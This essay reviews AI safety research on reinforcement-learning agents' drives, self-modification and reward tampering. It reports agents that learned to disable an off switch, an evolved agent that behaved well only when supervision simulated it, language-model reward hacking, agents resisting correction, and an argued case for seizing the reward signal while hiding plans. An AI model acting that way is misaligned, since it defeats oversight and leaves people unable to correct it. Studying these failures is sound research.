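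Langlois and Everitt also ran the same four algorithms in a world where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. The two that avoided the whisky learned to disable the switch, and the two that drank it left the switch alone. People would want an agent to avoid the whisky but accept the supervisor. Both interfere with what the agent does and lower its reward, though, and these algorithms either take account of both kinds of interference or ignore them both. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating the whisky as part of the environment and the supervisor as a change to the agent's action, but then the designer, not the agent, decides which kind of interference is bad.

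In another experiment, a supervisor first simulates what the agent would do, and steps in if it would exploit a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary method produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. This behaviour came from a search that kept whatever scored well, though it looks like an agent managing what others think of it. Clever behaviour around supervision is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents anything about itself.

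Language models now do well at Whisky and Gold without training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against a maximum the researchers put at about 45. These averages do not show whether a model walked around the flask or drank and reached the gold anyway. In the off-switch world, Çağatan and Zhao found a model that behaved safely only because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of Whisky and Gold in which the model is told only that the whisky is an item worth 5 points and has to learn the rest from experience.

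Even a perfect score would leave the main gap open. The whisky changes how well the agent can pursue its goals, but not the goals themselves, since the gold is still worth 50 to a drunken agent. The agents compare as follows:

| Simulation | Drive | Represents it? | Judges it? | Predicts its effect? | Can change its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | Learned from praise | Has a reward model but cannot consult it | No | No | No |
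| Yoshida and Man | Energy, own and partner's | Only its energy level | No | No | No |
| Sanyal | Energy, own and partner's | Yes, in its planning model | No | Its distress, but not its own lapses | No |
| Leike and colleagues (Sarsa) | Gold and whisky | Only whether it is drunk | No | Learns the cost of being drunk | Can avoid the whisky, but not alter the drive |

### Why the agent cannot see its own reward function

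Most of these gaps come from the way reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment. A standard problem consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function. The reward function belongs to the environment, so at each step the agent receives a number but not the function that produced it. Its actions are usually moves such as left or right, and none of them changes that function. Leike and colleagues call this strict separation "dualistic". They note that it is false of real machines, because a real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the world, and the agent's actions might affect that computer.

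Learning a value does not enable an agent to reason about its drives, because a learned value mixes facts about the world with facts about the drive. A low value for one corner of the grid might mean that there is no food there, or that food brings this agent little reward. The agent cannot tell which from the value alone, so it cannot work out what it would do if it cared less about food. A planning agent that learns to predict reward comes closer, but it may still treat reward as a property of places and things. Like a child who thinks that sweets are good, it predicts that food is good without recognizing that this is a fact about itself.

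*Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) contrasts the usual reward, which comes from the outside world, with reward that comes from an internal environment that registers states such as thirst. In *EVAAA*, Lee et al. (2025) built a three-dimensional survival world for agents with internal states of this kind. Such an agent has more internal states to observe, but to reason about a drive, it would also have to represent how those states turn into reward.

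### What could be added

A programmer can easily include any part of the reward function in what the agent observes, and add an action that changes it. Sanyal's λ would be an easy candidate. But some function outside the agent's control still has to turn everything, including λ, into the number that the agent learns from. If that function rewards low distress, whatever the current λ, the agent will tend to learn to get rid of its sympathy. If it always counts the partner's hunger at the original weight, the agent won't have that reason to do so. The programmer may therefore settle the result in advance by choosing this function.

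Some agents already choose their own goals. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe one by Cédric Colas and colleagues (2020) that learned to generate goals from a partner's language. It could then imagine new goals, which improved its exploration. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* describes a simulated fish that explores without instructions. These agents have more freedom than one that can only walk towards gold, but choosing what to explore is different from deciding whether to be curious. Frankfurt's wanton can also choose goals and plan for them without caring which of his desires moves him.

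In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) studied agents whose rewards change as the simulation runs, on the grounds that fixed rewards can limit how well agents adapt. This removes one artificial feature of the usual tests. But an agent's drives can change without the agent having any opinion about the change, as can happen to people during puberty.

Judgement is the hardest ability to add, partly because people disagree about what would count as judgement. The Sarsa agent in Whisky and Gold learns a low value for situations in which it is drunk. On Byrnes's account, a person disapproves of an urge when the thought of herself acting on it has a negative value, and a low value for "me, drunk" looks like a crude version of that. Watson would reply that the agent has only learned that drunkenness gets in the way of gold, and has no view on whether whisky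 or gold is worth wanting. Even by Byrnes's more generous standard, the match is only partial, because the low value is for being drunk and not for liking whisky. To match more closely, the agent would need to represent its liking for whisky and have some reason other than lost gold to find the thought of it unpleasant.

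## Could an agent keep a drive but stop it from governing what it does?

Sanyal's simulated agent passed food to its hungry partner because that was the only action that would stop the partner's hunger from counting against the agent. People who feel sympathy can usually relieve their distress in other ways, such as leaving the room, changing the channel or thinking about something else, without becoming less sympathetic people.

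In an example with invented numbers, an agent comes across somebody in distress. Watching the distress carries a penalty of 10 for the agent, while helping carries a penalty of 3 and ends the distress at once. The agent chooses the option with the lowest penalty, so it helps. If it can also look away, for a penalty of 1, it stops helping, although its sympathy has not changed and watching would still carry a penalty of 10. If the agent also disapproves of itself for looking away, and this adds a penalty of 4, the total for looking away rises to 5 and the agent helps again.

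| Illustrative case | Watch | Help | Look away | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can only watch or help | 10 | 3 | – | Helps |
| It can also look away | 10 | 3 | 1 | Looks away |
| It disapproves of looking away | 10 | 3 | 5 | Helps |

The agent's penalty is D for watching, H for helping, and L + S for looking away, where S is its self-disapproval. It helps when H is smaller than both D and L + S. If H is 3 and L is 1, any S above 2 makes looking away worse than helping. But in the middle row of the table, raising D by strengthening the agent's sympathy doesn't make it help. Even if D were 20 or 200, it would still look away for a penalty of 1. So if an agent in a closed room starts helping above a certain strength of sympathy, a researcher can't assume that the same strength would make it help in a room with a door.

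This assumes that looking away ends the feeling completely. The woman whose friend was in hospital could not see him and still felt awful, because her sympathy responded to what she believed. If we leave out self-disapproval and a fraction *q* of the distress remains after the agent looks away, the total penalty for looking away is L + *q*D, or 1 + 10*q*. The agent then helps if *q* is more than 0.2. If D rises from 10 to 20, that threshold falls to 0.1. So a stronger drive does produce more helping if some of the feeling remains when the victim is out of sight.

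### What reflection adds

An agent could produce the results in all three rows of the table without reflecting on anything. A simple learning program that can turn its head will eventually do so near a suffering partner, receive a smaller penalty, and then do it more often. If the programmer then adds a penalty of 4 for turning the head, the program will go back to helping.

A reflective agent can find the option by reasoning rather than by chance. A nurse who knows that visiting hours upset her can take her break when they begin, before she has seen anyone cry. She can also think of means that nobody has offered her, such as asking a colleague to open the letters from patients' families, whereas the simple program can only combine the moves in its code.

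The same understanding can make looking away harder. If the simple program is penalized only for turning its head, it will probably learn to stand behind walls instead. The nurse can see that taking a break at three and leaving letters unopened are both ways of looking away, and disapprove of both. But she can also excuse the break by telling herself that she gets hungry at three.

Reflection also lets someone resist a drive for reasons that don't come from that drive. A father holding his screaming toddler still for a vaccination fully feels her distress and doesn't look away, but he keeps hold of her arm because he wants to protect her from measles. On Byrnes's account, his reasons would still rest on innate drives, though not on the one that makes him want to let go. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes this kind of case as a real fault of sympathy, which can lead someone to relieve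 a person's distress now but leave that person worse off later, or to help one person by harming another.

So if agents could suppress their drives, a simulation's result could reverse in either direction. Agents that helped in the test might have looked away if they had known how, while those that did harm out of short-sighted sympathy, or ate all the food because they were hungry, might have behaved better if they could have suppressed those drives.

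### How people shut each other out

Byrnes thinks that sympathy routinely motivates people to ignore suffering, and he lists five ways they do it. A commuter passing a man asleep in a doorway, for example, can think about his train. He can look at the man's sores instead of his face, so that he doesn't quite react to him as a person. He can see him as a thief, which on Byrnes's theory reverses the sympathy circuit's response, or as somebody unimportant, which weakens it. Or he can decide that the man likes sleeping outdoors. People don't usually choose one of these on purpose. Byrnes writes in the *Notes* that they constantly make an implicit decision about whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, depending largely on which feels better. An AGI that made the same decision about humanity might end up as indifferent to us as most people are to bacteria.

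Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and offers three partial answers. People enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, which he attributes to Approval Reward. Anxiety draws their attention back to what they would like to forget. Other social drives, such as love or a wish for company, keep them near the friend anyway.

The self-disapproval in the worked example corresponds to the first of these, but it may not deter Alice from avoiding Bob altogether. People tend to blame someone who gets involved with a problem and fails to solve it, but not someone who never went near it. Byrnes explains this by what bystanders can observe. If Alice talks to Bob while he is suffering and then strolls off, they learn something about her sympathy. If she is abroad or doesn't know he is suffering, they learn nothing. Alice therefore does best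 to stay away from the start, since crossing the road early spares her both the distress and the blame. If her opinion of herself follows the opinions of others, as Byrnes thinks it largely does, the penalty of 4 may apply to turning away from Bob but not to planning a route that avoids him.

Byrnes is also unsure how far disapproval depends on the chance of being found out. He writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable agent might know that nobody could catch it. But he also points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though neither would report them.

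### Do people choose to feel for strangers?

The main experimental evidence comes from *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019), which measured how often people choose to share a stranger's feelings. On each of about 40 turns, a participant picks one of two decks of cards and then sees a photograph, in some versions of a child refugee. With one deck, she has to try to feel what the person feels and write a sentence about it, and with the other, she stays detached and writes down the person's age and sex. A timer keeps her on the page equally long either way, and nobody asks her for money.

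Across 11 studies with 1,204 people recruited online, participants chose the empathy deck 35.5 per cent of the time. This was 0.64 standard deviations below an even split, a fairly large gap for psychology. The odds of choosing empathy fell by about 2 per cent with each turn.

Cameron and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding the mental work of empathising, so this result fits the middle row of the table less well than it first appears to. In three of the studies, some of the photographs showed happy people, and participants avoided sharing their feelings just as often, even though there was no pain to escape. In the last study, everyone had to empathise, for either three or ten seconds, and participants who reported being more upset were no less likely to choose the longer time. Participants rated the empathy deck as more effortful and more unpleasant, and thought they were worse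 at it. When the researchers told people after a practice round that they had empathised better than 95 per cent of others, the avoidance disappeared. In one study these people chose empathy 48 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent among people told they were average, and in another the figures were 51 and 33 per cent.

Some of this depends on the task. The photographs came with no story, so participants knew little about the people in them. When Cameron and colleagues described what had happened to the people in a supplementary study, participants preferred to empathise. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, repeated the experiment with 296 Americans and registered their predictions beforehand. Their participants chose empathy 34 per cent of the time for single faces, almost the same as in the original. For photographs of groups,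 the same participants chose it 53 per cent of the time, which is only just distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.047). Empathising with a group took about as much effort as empathising with one person, but describing a group was noticeably harder than describing one person. Participants may therefore have been choosing between two tasks that both took effort, whereas outside the laboratory people can usually avoid empathising with a stranger without having to do something else that takes effort.

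The evidence that people avoid empathy is stronger than the evidence that they avoid it because it takes effort. Two studies from 2026 gave the task to people with brain damage and to comparison groups. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* found no significant link between how demanding people rated empathy and how often they chose it. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, healthy participants rated the empathy deck as more effortful, but those who found it hardest were not significantly less likely to pick it. That study had only 20 to 24 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Cameron and colleagues had found that choosing empathy correlated only modestly with effort (–0.23) and with feeling competent (0.39).

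The task also measures empathy only as catching someone else's feeling, whereas Byrnes's Sympathy Reward includes something closer to compassion, or caring about the person. *Pandora's Box* summarises another series of studies, each with 62 to 215 participants, who could choose to feel compassion for someone in a photograph. They too mostly preferred to stay objective. *Empathy at the Gates*, a review, adds that people are readier to bear the burdens of empathy for their relatives, so their responses to a stranger's photograph may be a poor guide to how they treat their family.

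Whatever its cause, the choice was related to willingness to help. In the study with three and ten seconds, people who chose the longer time more often also said they would give more to a children's charity (a correlation of 0.32), although the donation was hypothetical.

### One child or eight

Psychologists have described a version of the worked example in people. According to a model that John Dovidio and colleagues set out in 1991, seeing an emergency produces unpleasant arousal, which people want to reduce. They help if helping demands little of them. Otherwise they tell themselves that someone else will do it or that the situation is not so serious, or they leave. In 1994 Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd found that people who expected helping to demand a lot of them chose to hear a less moving version of an appeal.

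In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) used this idea to explain why people often feel less for many victims than for one. They proposed that people expect their feelings for a crowd to be burdensome, and so prevent them from arising. A more common explanation is that a crowd doesn't trigger much emotion in the first place.

In their first experiment, 120 students saw photographs of either one or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. The researchers told half of the students that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who expected no such question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected it felt slightly less for eight, though that difference could easily have been due to chance. The expectation changed the effect of the number of children (p = 0.03), which was the result that mattered for the theory.

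The second experiment tracked the feeling as it developed. Sixty students who expected to be asked for money moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Among students who scored well on a questionnaire about managing their emotions, those who saw more children were less upset, and the number of children accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Among students who scored badly, the number of children made no significant difference. When the skilled students saw eight children, their ratings stayed low throughout, rather than rising and then falling as they would have if the students had felt the emotion and pushed it down.

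In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel. Among those told to stay detached, students who saw eight children were less upset than students who saw one (p = 0.05), while those told to feel showed no clear difference. This is the paper's only direct manipulation of emotional control, and it is weaker than it looks because, among students who saw eight children, those told to stay detached were not significantly less upset than those told to feel (p = 0.32).

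Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with a much larger sample of 1,177 Americans and did not reproduce its result. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one whether or not they were told to expect a request for money, and being told made no significant difference to the effect of numbers (p = 0.913). The original design may also have been flawed, since 59 per cent of participants who were told nothing about donating expected a request anyway, presumably because the photographs looked like a charity advertisement. But when Hagman and colleagues grouped participants by what they had actually expected, those expecting a request reported more compassion, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

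Hagman and colleagues did not repeat the other two experiments, and they say their result does not refute the whole theory. But it removes the best evidence that people reduce their compassion to save money. Together with the result on happy faces, it leaves a gap between what psychologists have measured and what the worked example assumes. Clearly, people often choose not to engage with other people's feelings, but psychologists have shown less convincingly that they do this because their sympathy would otherwise make them help.

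### Would looking away be enough?

The worked example also assumes that sympathy is a discomfort and that whoever feels it wants to be rid of it. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) presents a rival view, Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that concern for someone in need produces a wish for that person's welfare as an end in itself. Looking away doesn't satisfy that wish, because the other person is still suffering.

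In Batson's best-known experiment, students watched a young woman apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some would have to watch the whole session if they refused, while others could leave early. Among those who could leave early, most who felt little empathy left, while most of those whom the researchers had led to feel more empathy offered to take the shocks.

In the worked example, this replaces the penalty of 4 for being someone who looks away with a penalty of 4 for leaving the person in distress. The agent makes the same choice either way, so the experiment cannot easily distinguish the two motives. Byrnes could say that the students who stayed were protecting their self-image. If a third person stepped in to help, an agent that cared about the victim would be content to go, while one that cared about its own record might still feel bad about having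 gone. This difference would matter a good deal in a machine, because the second agent could avoid the penalty by changing what it counts as looking away.

### Resisting the biscuits

Research on self-control covers far more cases, though nearly all of them concern appetites and chores. Researchers usually interrupt people at random times during the day and ask whether any recent desire conflicted with another goal, whether they resisted it, and whether they gave in. Several groups have adapted this method from a 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues.

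*Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* reports 41,461 such answers from roughly 700 people. These people were in conflict with themselves about a third of the time. Only a fifth of those conflicts involved resisting a temptation, most often food, followed by media and sleep. In the rest, people struggled to start or continue something, usually studying. Suppressing a drive is thus a fairly small part of everyday self-control, and very little of what these studies record looks like someone resisting sympathy.

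Other groups have looked for signs of self-control in the brain. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* measured an electrical signal that the brain produces within a fraction of a second of a mistake, then questioned participants up to 56 times over a week to count how often they acted on desires that conflicted with their goals. *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making* used the same kind of week-long survey. It found that activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, while participants made choices in the laboratory predicted their self-control outside it. These correlations suggest that noticing errors and weighing options are related to restraint, but they don't show that either signal causes it.

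*No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* followed 331 people for up to six years and found no sign that everyday lapses in self-control led to addictive behaviour, or that addictive behaviour led to more lapses. But only 170 people were still answering the daily questions at the end, and those who left may have included the people whose lives had gone most wrong.

What a reflective agent could do about a drive depends more on when it exerts control than on how much control it exerts. James Gross, a psychologist who studies how people manage emotion, distinguishes controlling what gives rise to a feeling from controlling what one does once the feeling has arrived. With Angela Duckworth and Tamar Gendler, he argued in 2016 that the same distinction applies to temptation. Impulses tend to grow, so a student who leaves her phone at home usually finds it easier to resist than one who leaves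 it face down on the desk. Byrnes's account of planning in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* fits this. His sleeper can hold the thought of getting up firmly in mind, which is unpleasant, or she can promise herself a mocha at the station if she arrives early. The promise works only because she knows what will tempt her in ten minutes.

Early control is also harder for others to detect. An observer can see the student who resists her phone reach for it and put it down again, but would see no sign of restraint in the student who left hers at home. Likewise, an agent that tries to avoid others in distress might still help whenever it does meet one, and a researcher who counted only those meetings would give it a perfect score.

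### Where suppression fails, and whether it would fail in a machine

Late control often goes wrong. In the 1980s Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear. The bear kept coming to mind, and when the researchers later told the same people to think about it, they thought about it more than people who had never tried to avoid it. Wegner came to believe that the effort defeats itself because the mind has to keep checking for the thought it is trying to keep out. Control also uses up attention. Cameron and colleagues cite experiments in which people who tried to reinterpret an emotion already under way did worse on a test of concentration.

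Some drives get stronger until they override a person's reasons for resisting them. If the penalty for thirst rises by 1 every hour and a person's reasons for not drinking are worth a constant 40, she will drink after 40 hours. The drive to breathe is even harder to resist. Nobody can suffocate by holding their breath, whatever their reasons, because brainstem circuits take over the muscles. Hunger falls somewhere between thirst and breathing, since hunger strikers have starved to death with food in reach.

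With sympathy, unlike any of these, the penalty for a stranger's suffering doesn't build up in the observer and may disappear once he stops thinking about the stranger. People can ignore a famine for years, far longer than they can ignore their own thirst. Social drives, which Byrnes hopes will keep an AGI safe, are therefore among the easier ones for a reflective agent to suppress.

An artificial agent would share some of these limits only if its programmers put them in. In Byrnes's account, the innate drive that makes willpower unpleasant would be a term in an AGI's reward function. If the programmers left it out, the agent could stick to any plan for as long as it liked, provided it found the image of itself following that plan at all attractive. It would never give in to a passing temptation to cheat, but the thought of somebody in trouble wouldn't distract it either, which is a reason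 for a programmer to keep the drive.

Rebound is harder to predict. If Wegner is right, it should affect any mind that has to search for a thought to exclude it. A software agent might avoid that search by blocking the thought's source. For example, it might filter its own camera feed, or hand a task to a simpler program that has no sympathy and ask only for the result. Managers do something similar when they tell their staff they don't want to know the details.

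If an agent's sympathy responds to its beliefs, as the fear does in Byrnes's spider example, the crudest escapes, such as filtering the camera, would gain it little as long as it still believed that someone was suffering. But most of the commuter's tricks in the doorway work by changing beliefs. If the agent can persuade itself that the man is comfortable, or that he isn't really a person, its sympathy will have nothing to react to. How easily it could do so depends on how much its wishes affect its conclusions, and nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI would be more or less prone to this than people are.

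Programmers could instead make sympathy more like breathing, so that above some level of distress it overrides the agent's plans. This would prevent the agent from looking away, but also from holding the toddler still, and anyone could control the agent by crying.

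## When would an agent alter its own drives?

An agent that copes with sympathy by avoiding people in distress has to keep avoiding them, and it will sometimes fail. If it could edit its own reward function, it could remove the discomfort permanently. Whether Sanyal's agent would turn off its sympathy depends on whether it evaluates the future using its present drive or the altered one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what follows from different ways of scoring. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have from then on. A utility function gives whatever has happened so far a score between 0 and 1, much as a reward function does. The agent can pick any utility function, including the one it already has.

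As in Q-learning, the agent discounts later scores, multiplying a score that is *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is the discount factor. Under any utility function, the score for each step is at most 1, so the largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 – γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Let u_now be the utility function that the agent has when it decides, u_k the one it will have *k* steps later, and h_k everything that has happened by then. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent, which value a plan as follows:

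Hedonistic: E_same[ Σ γ^*k* × u_k(h_k) ]

Ignorant: E_same[ Σ γ^*k* × u_now(h_k) ]

Realistic: E_true[ Σ γ^*k* × u_now(h_k) ]

E_same averages over the futures the agent would expect if it kept choosing actions as it does now. E_true averages over the futures it expects when it accounts for how the rewrite will change its later choices. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the standard it will have at that moment. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their present standard, but only the realistic agent foresees that the rewrite will change its behavior.

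Suppose an agent's utility function measures how well fed its partner is. On its present course the agent scores 0.6 at every step, and with γ at 0.9 the total is 0.6 × 10 = 6. It could rewrite the function so that it always returns 1. The new total would be 10 by the new standard. But the rewritten agent would have no reason to feed anybody, so the partner would go hungry and the total by the old standard would be 0. Counting from the first step after the rewrite, the agents compare their options like this:

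| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent values the rewrite at 6 because it expects to go on feeding its partner afterwards. It is wrong, and if it happens to choose the rewrite, the partner starves. The Q-learning agent that drank the whisky made a similar mistake.

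Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. The hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a function that always returns 1, because this earns the maximum value, 1/(1 – γ). For the ignorant agent, they compare two plans that do the same thing in the world and differ only in how they rewrite the agent. The agent predicts the same events under both plans and scores them by the same function, so it has no reason to prefer either.

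The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted as well as possible so far, and is considering a successor that would act worse, by the original standard, after some observation that might occur. The agent foresees this, so it values that successor below one that would act well. Since it always picks the best option, it won't choose the worse successor. Any successor it chooses must therefore act as well as the original would have. The same reasoning applies to that successor's choice of successor, and so on.

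The realistic agent can still change itself. It would accept a rewrite that made its calculations faster without changing its behaviour, so programmers don't need to forbid or penalise self-modification. They do need to make sure the agent understands what a rewrite would do and judges the rewrite by its present goals.

### Keeping a goal

The idea that agents will protect their goals is older than the proof. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to become more efficient, acquire resources, stay switched on and keep its goal from changing (recounted in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, 2026). He reasoned that an agent would protect its goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still wants it.

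*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves by contradiction that an agent will not switch to another policy, meaning another rule for choosing actions. If switching were strictly better by the agent's present standard, the other policy would have to do better than the present one after some observation. But Hibbard defined the present policy as always picking the best available combination of action and successor, so no other policy can do better. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing outside the agent can alter its program.

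Hibbard's result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent would satisfy the result too, because it sees no difference between changing and staying the same, and the rule then tells it to stay the same. Their own theorem doesn't need this rule, since a realistic agent can settle ties however it likes and will still end up with a successor that serves the original goal equally well.

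Programmers might regret building such an agent. If they made its sympathy too strong or aimed it at the wrong things, the agent would resist correction. If they meant it to keep learning what people value, it might turn that learning off, because the learning would change its goal. It might also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the information that the utility function receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a command for making its own utility function always return 1. A realistic program doesn't use the command, because its later self would play badly. But if its utility depends on the result reported by the chessboard software, it may still hack that software to report wins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further, arguing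 that seizing control of its own reward signal is the only rational course for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. Such an agent would have reason to hide its plan until people could no longer stop it.

Hibbard's remedy is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and a false picture of happy dogs would only make it harder for him to look after them. This resembles a sympathy drive that responds to what the agent believes. Hibbard shows that the remedy works in two small examples, but he doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

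### Small mistakes can grow

These proofs assume that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. They take an agent whose first plan falls short of the best possible total by at most a small amount ε, and ask how badly its later selves might do. From step *t* onwards, the expected loss can be as large as

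ε / γ^(*t* – 1)

until it reaches 1/(1 – γ), when there is nothing left to lose.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ that starts at step *t* counts today for only γ^(*t* – 1) × δ. So the agent can install a successor that will do great harm much later and still judge its plan to be within ε of the best. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.82 at step 21, and its maximum of 10 by step 45. With γ at 0.99, the maximum is 100, which the loss reaches after about 690 steps.

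Other faults don't build up this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most 0.05 at each step, it can lose up to 2 × 0.05/(1 – 0.9) = 1 out of a possible 10. The loss may persist, but self-modification doesn't make it worse, because the agent never makes a change that looks bad to it. Tětek and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that have mistaken beliefs or are too impatient.

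The growing loss is a worst case in a model where agents can rewrite themselves completely at any time and nobody corrects them. Somebody who really cared so little about the future would have lost only 0.1. But programmers often discount future rewards only to keep the calculations manageable, and they would mind if the agent stopped feeding anyone after 45 steps. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew how fallible it was would be more reluctant to change itself, and its reasoning about its own errors could also be wrong.

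Everitt, Marcus Hutter and others later used cause-and-effect diagrams to work out when a reinforcement-learning agent gains by tampering with its reward process. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they found that having the agent judge outcomes by its current reward function removes the incentive to tamper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to change that goal. The test caps the value of having a new goal at the value of keeping the old one, and checks whether the agent's best action changes. In the worked example, a cap like this would lower the value the hedonistic agent places on the rewrite from 10 to 6, leaving it no reason to prefer the rewrite.

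An agent could also keep its goal but damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that repeatedly rewrite their own learning process on limited evidence. It proves that a standard guarantee, that what these agents learn will carry over to new cases, holds only if there is a fixed limit on how complex a pattern they could fit, whatever rewrites they make. Without that limit, an agent may become so flexible a learner that it memorises its data. It might still care about its partner as much as before but be unable to learn what its partner needs.

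### Why a brain-like agent fits none of the three types

The agents in these theorems have a single utility function, which stays the same unless they rewrite it. A brain-like agent would have both a reward function and learned values. Like the realistic agent, it would judge a proposed change to a drive by its current values. But reward keeps retraining the learned values, so they can change without the agent deciding to change them. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as self-modification. In their framework, a Q-learning agent follows the same policy throughout, even though its behaviour changes as it learns.

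Rewriting the reward function would also have a delayed effect. Suppose a brain-like agent has come to want its partner fed, and then sets its reward to 1 whatever happens. The next morning it still wants its partner fed, because the rewrite has not changed its learned values. But feeding the partner now brings no more reward than doing nothing, so with further training the wish will probably fade.

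Whether the agent would accept the rewrite depends on what it already wants and how well it understands its training. If it cares about the partner and foresees the fading, it will refuse, like the realistic agent. If it cares about the partner but doesn't know that reward trains its desires, it may think the rewrite is harmless, like the ignorant agent. If it has come to want the reward itself, it will accept, like the hedonistic agent.

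The agent could also want both its own future reward and its partner's welfare. Suppose it gives them weights of *w* and 1 – *w*, and currently gets 0.6 of each per step. Over ten steps, carrying on is worth 6 whatever *w* is. The rewrite would produce 10 of its own reward and no welfare for its partner, which is worth 10*w*, so the agent accepts if *w* is above 0.6. An agent with *w* at 0.5 would refuse. If training raised *w* to 0.65 over the next year, it would accept, although nobody had altered its reward function and it had made no mistake in its reasoning.

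### Too much training, or too little

Byrnes expects training to keep pushing an agent's desires towards whatever the reward function rewards. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) he distinguishes two kinds of learning. If somebody tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, he learns a fact, and his desires stay the same. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he starts wanting to do it again. He calls this second process, in which reward shapes desires, "sculpting".

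In the simplest version, after each experience the agent moves its learned value V a fraction α of the way towards the reward r:

new V = V + α × (r – V)

Suppose an agent dislikes deceiving people and assigns deception a value of –0.5. It tells a few half-truths that hardly seem to count, and because nobody notices, each brings a reward of 1. If α is 0.1, the value rises to –0.35, then –0.215, then –0.094. After the fourth half-truth it is just above zero, so the agent now finds deception slightly attractive. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, because the agent's desires fit the reward function too well, including the parts that its programmers got wrong.

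An agent that saw this coming could try to prevent it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so he has never had the experience that would train the desire. The agent could likewise refuse to tell the first half-truth. It might also have more direct methods that people lack, such as setting α to zero for that desire, or building a button that pauses a change to its desires so it can inspect the change before accepting it.

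Byrnes thinks that AGIs will want to protect their desires by default, for much the same reason that Omohundro gave. He imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a disarmament project that is going well. The man would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then stop working on the project. The argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future, and Byrnes doesn't think that protecting even those is inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want and attribute them to growing older and wiser. Some even seek out such changes, which suggests that they aren't always just making the best of something they can't avoid.

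Whether this protection is good for programmers depends on which desires the agent has when it becomes able to protect them, since it could keep an agent honest or prevent a ruthless one from being corrected. Byrnes points out that the outcome may depend on the order in which the agent acquired its desires, or even on the random numbers used in training. This is a problem for testing drives in simulation if the simulated agents can't interfere with their training. Such tests show where a reward function leads over a million steps, but a reflective agent with the same reward function might stop the process after ten thousand steps and keep the desires it had at that point.

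Programmers could also stop the training themselves, but the agent might then have too little training, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. Suppose they make "human flourishing" seem very good to the agent and prevent any further change to that desire. People in an unprecedented situation can keep consulting their social instincts about whether it counts as flourishing. An agent without those instincts has only a set of associations, and a strange new technology might fit half of them and violate the rest. Byrnes describes the choice between too much training and too little as "pick your poison" and has no solution to it.

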